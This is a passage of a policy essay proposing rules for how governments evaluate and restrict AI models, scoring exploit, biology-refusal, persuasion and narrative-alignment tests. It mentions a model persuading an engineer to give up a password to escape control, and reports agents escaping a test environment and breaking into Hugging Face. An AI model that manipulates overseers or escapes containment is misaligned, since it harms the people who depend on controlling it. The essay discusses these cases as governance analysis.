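The Pentagon's case shows why evaluators should be separate from negotiators, because the under secretary who assessed Anthropic as a risk was also bargaining with it. But separation can leave evaluators with little influence. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the export order, and that its evaluations had little influence on what happened. The duty to cite the findings is meant to prevent this. Officials could still overrule the evaluators, but they would have to say so in writing.

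The Federation of American Scientists' plan for outside assessors would help with technical mistakes. It would do less to guard against political influence, because the Defense Department, which has spent much of 2026 in litigation with Anthropic, would choose the centers. A center that depends on another department would be a better choice for Anthropic's models. AISI could also provide a second opinion, but Conner has asked whether the secret framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

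The deadlines can come from the FRONTIER Act, but the duty to sue should fall on the government, as in *Freedman*. In an emergency, officials could restrict a model immediately and would then have 10 days to file a case (new). The judge and the company's security-cleared lawyers would see the classified annex. Bolton's lawyers had no such access when the judge questioned the government in a closed hearing.

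The rule about changing the list is there because Kyle's letter and the biology policy depended on officials who could change their minds. Evaluators could still add new tasks without a vote, but they couldn't classify misinformation as a cyberattack.

The last rule would have covered Lutnick's use of export law. The Cato Institute would also make officials disclose relevant communications with AI companies, except for classified or private information. A log of such contacts would have helped outsiders judge the request to delay GPT-5.6.

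### The rules applied to four tests

| Test | On the closed list? | Can evaluators measure uplift? | Does it pass the swap test? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit development | Yes | Yes | Yes | Officials may use the result to restrict a model |
| Biology refusals | Only requests that would help someone make a weapon | Only with a separate test of accuracy or skill | It should, but evaluators need to check | Evaluators may run it, but the refusal score can't justify a restriction by itself |
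| Political persuasion | No | Yes, as a change in opinion | Yes, with balanced positions and fair grading | Research only, by a body with no say over releases |
| Narrative alignment | No | No | No | It doesn't belong in a dangerous-capability evaluation |

**Exploit development** is the easiest test to approve. Just Security argues that a model either exploits a real vulnerability or it doesn't, which makes the test less contested than one for help with a biological weapon. The score depends only on whether the model broke in, whether the simulated target is a labor union or a conservative church.

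The threshold still requires judgment, partly because a simulated network may lack defenders. It can also be hard to tell whether a model is helping an attacker or a defender. Frazier cites a security executive who thought the information from Amazon's jailbreak was far more valuable to defenders. Evaluators should therefore count working attacks against realistic targets rather than treat every flaw as a danger. By that standard, Amazon's technique might justify further tests, but on Anthropic's evidence it wouldn't justify withdrawing the model.

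The rules allow **biology refusals** on stricter terms. Every prompt needs a written explanation of how a correct answer would help someone make a weapon. BioTIER comes fairly close to meeting this requirement, but CAISI's private list doesn't yet qualify. CAISI could keep its questions in the classified annex, publish its rule for selecting them, and let independent biologists with clearances check the list.

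A prompt asking whether a pandemic virus came from a laboratory has to come off the list, because a model can discuss the evidence without helping anyone make a virus. A request for the missing steps of an unpublished method to make that virus more transmissible can stay. For the swap test, evaluators could have two users ask the same technical question, one after saying they support vaccine mandates and the other after saying they oppose them. Graders should give identical answers the same score.

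A refusal score is also of little use in judging an open-weight model, because people can remove the safeguards, as Leicht points out in *Locked Down*. Before any open-weight release, evaluators should test what the model can do without its safeguards, and officials should base their decision on the results.

**Political persuasion** shows why a fair test isn't always appropriate for a government to use. The main score in AISI's study would pass the swap test, but persuading people isn't a listed harm, so officials couldn't set a maximum score or delay a model's release for being persuasive. AISI can do this research now because it has no power over releases. If Parliament gives it that power, as a committee of MPs wants, AISI should hand the research to a university or another body without it.

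Persuasion can also help a model escape human control, a danger on SB 53's list, for example by convincing an engineer to give it a password. Evaluators could test for this with a conversation about passwords, which would also predict the danger better than a conversation about housing policy. A campaign that sends voters the wrong election date is a harder case. It can do damage, and evaluators could test for it equally with both parties' voters, but it isn't on SB 53's list. Legislators would have to add it openly and define it as narrowly as they would define a crime.

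**Narrative alignment**, CAISI's score for agreement with Chinese government talking points, fails every rule for criteria. A model scores high if it agrees with a flagged statement and low if it asserts the opposite, so the score depends by design on which side the model takes. Nobody has defined how much agreement would be dangerous. Officials who made American developers lower their scores would also face a constitutional problem. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, warns that regulating the contents of documents that encode a model's values raises First Amendment problems.

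Under this verdict, a government body with no role in releases could still study foreign censorship. An embassy could also check whether a chatbot it plans to buy repeats foreign propaganda, as long as it applied the same test to every supplier and kept the result out of decisions about public release.

The reported flaws in DeepSeek's code could be graded without judging opinions. If a mention of Tibet made a model's code less secure, and the grader couldn't see the prompt, the score would change because of the code, not the grader's opinions. Officials could use that result if the flaws were serious enough to help someone carry out a listed cyberattack.

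### Four objections

Closed lists miss new dangers. The 2012 biology rules left out coronaviruses, and AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* prefers a bottom-up process that is "slower and messier" than licensing but can adapt as technology changes. A list of harms should last longer than a list of viruses, because new methods often lead to familiar damage. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, as LawAI, a legal research group, recounts. Few people would have predicted that incident, but California's 2025 law already listed both cyberattacks without human oversight and evasion of a developer's control. (The damage was presumably far below the law's threshold.)

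A closed list would still miss some dangers. If trading agents crashed a stock market without committing a listed crime, SB 53 wouldn't cover it. Congress could let officials add a harm for 90 days, with the addition lapsing unless Congress voted to keep it (new). The law should forbid temporary additions that depend on what people say or come to believe. That would sometimes leave officials waiting for Congress while a real danger grew, which is the main drawback of a closed list.

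The annex exists because publishing more could help attackers. Criminals can learn which model to try from even a short summary saying that it passed a hacking threshold. But companies already advertise such abilities, and a restriction makes the danger public anyway. A more serious problem is that officials may put too much in the annex, so the court that reviews a restriction should be able to order the release of anything that doesn't need to be secret.

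Courts can be slow. *Bernstein* took eight years, and Mark and Scher warn that ordinary administrative procedure may also be too slow for AI. The Center for Data Innovation notes that safety reviews for new aircraft take five to nine years. Under the proposed rules, though, the government can stop a dangerous model without waiting for a judge. Delay becomes a problem when the order is about to expire. A judge who needed more time could extend it once, for a fixed period.

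An order can also end before a court can examine it, as Anthropic's did after 18 days. If companies could claim damages for an unjustified restriction, the case could continue after officials withdrew the order (new). Officials might then hesitate to act on an uncertain but real threat, so the law should limit damages to cases where officials had no reasonable evidence or acted in retaliation.

A determined government could still ignore all these rules. The president's ban on Anthropic didn't rely on an evaluation, and officials can make a demand by phone without logging it. But rules make it easier to prove that officials did something wrong. Judge Lin could find a violation in the Pentagon's risk assessment partly because regulations had assigned the assessment to a different official. In Bolton's case, by contrast, Knight could point only to custom when the White House replaced her decision.

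The rules help least when a company quietly gives in to a political demand. Its customers may never learn why a model's answers changed, and under current law they would struggle to sue even if they did. Congress could protect employees and evaluators who report such a demand, and let users challenge one they can document (new), but someone would still have to come forward.
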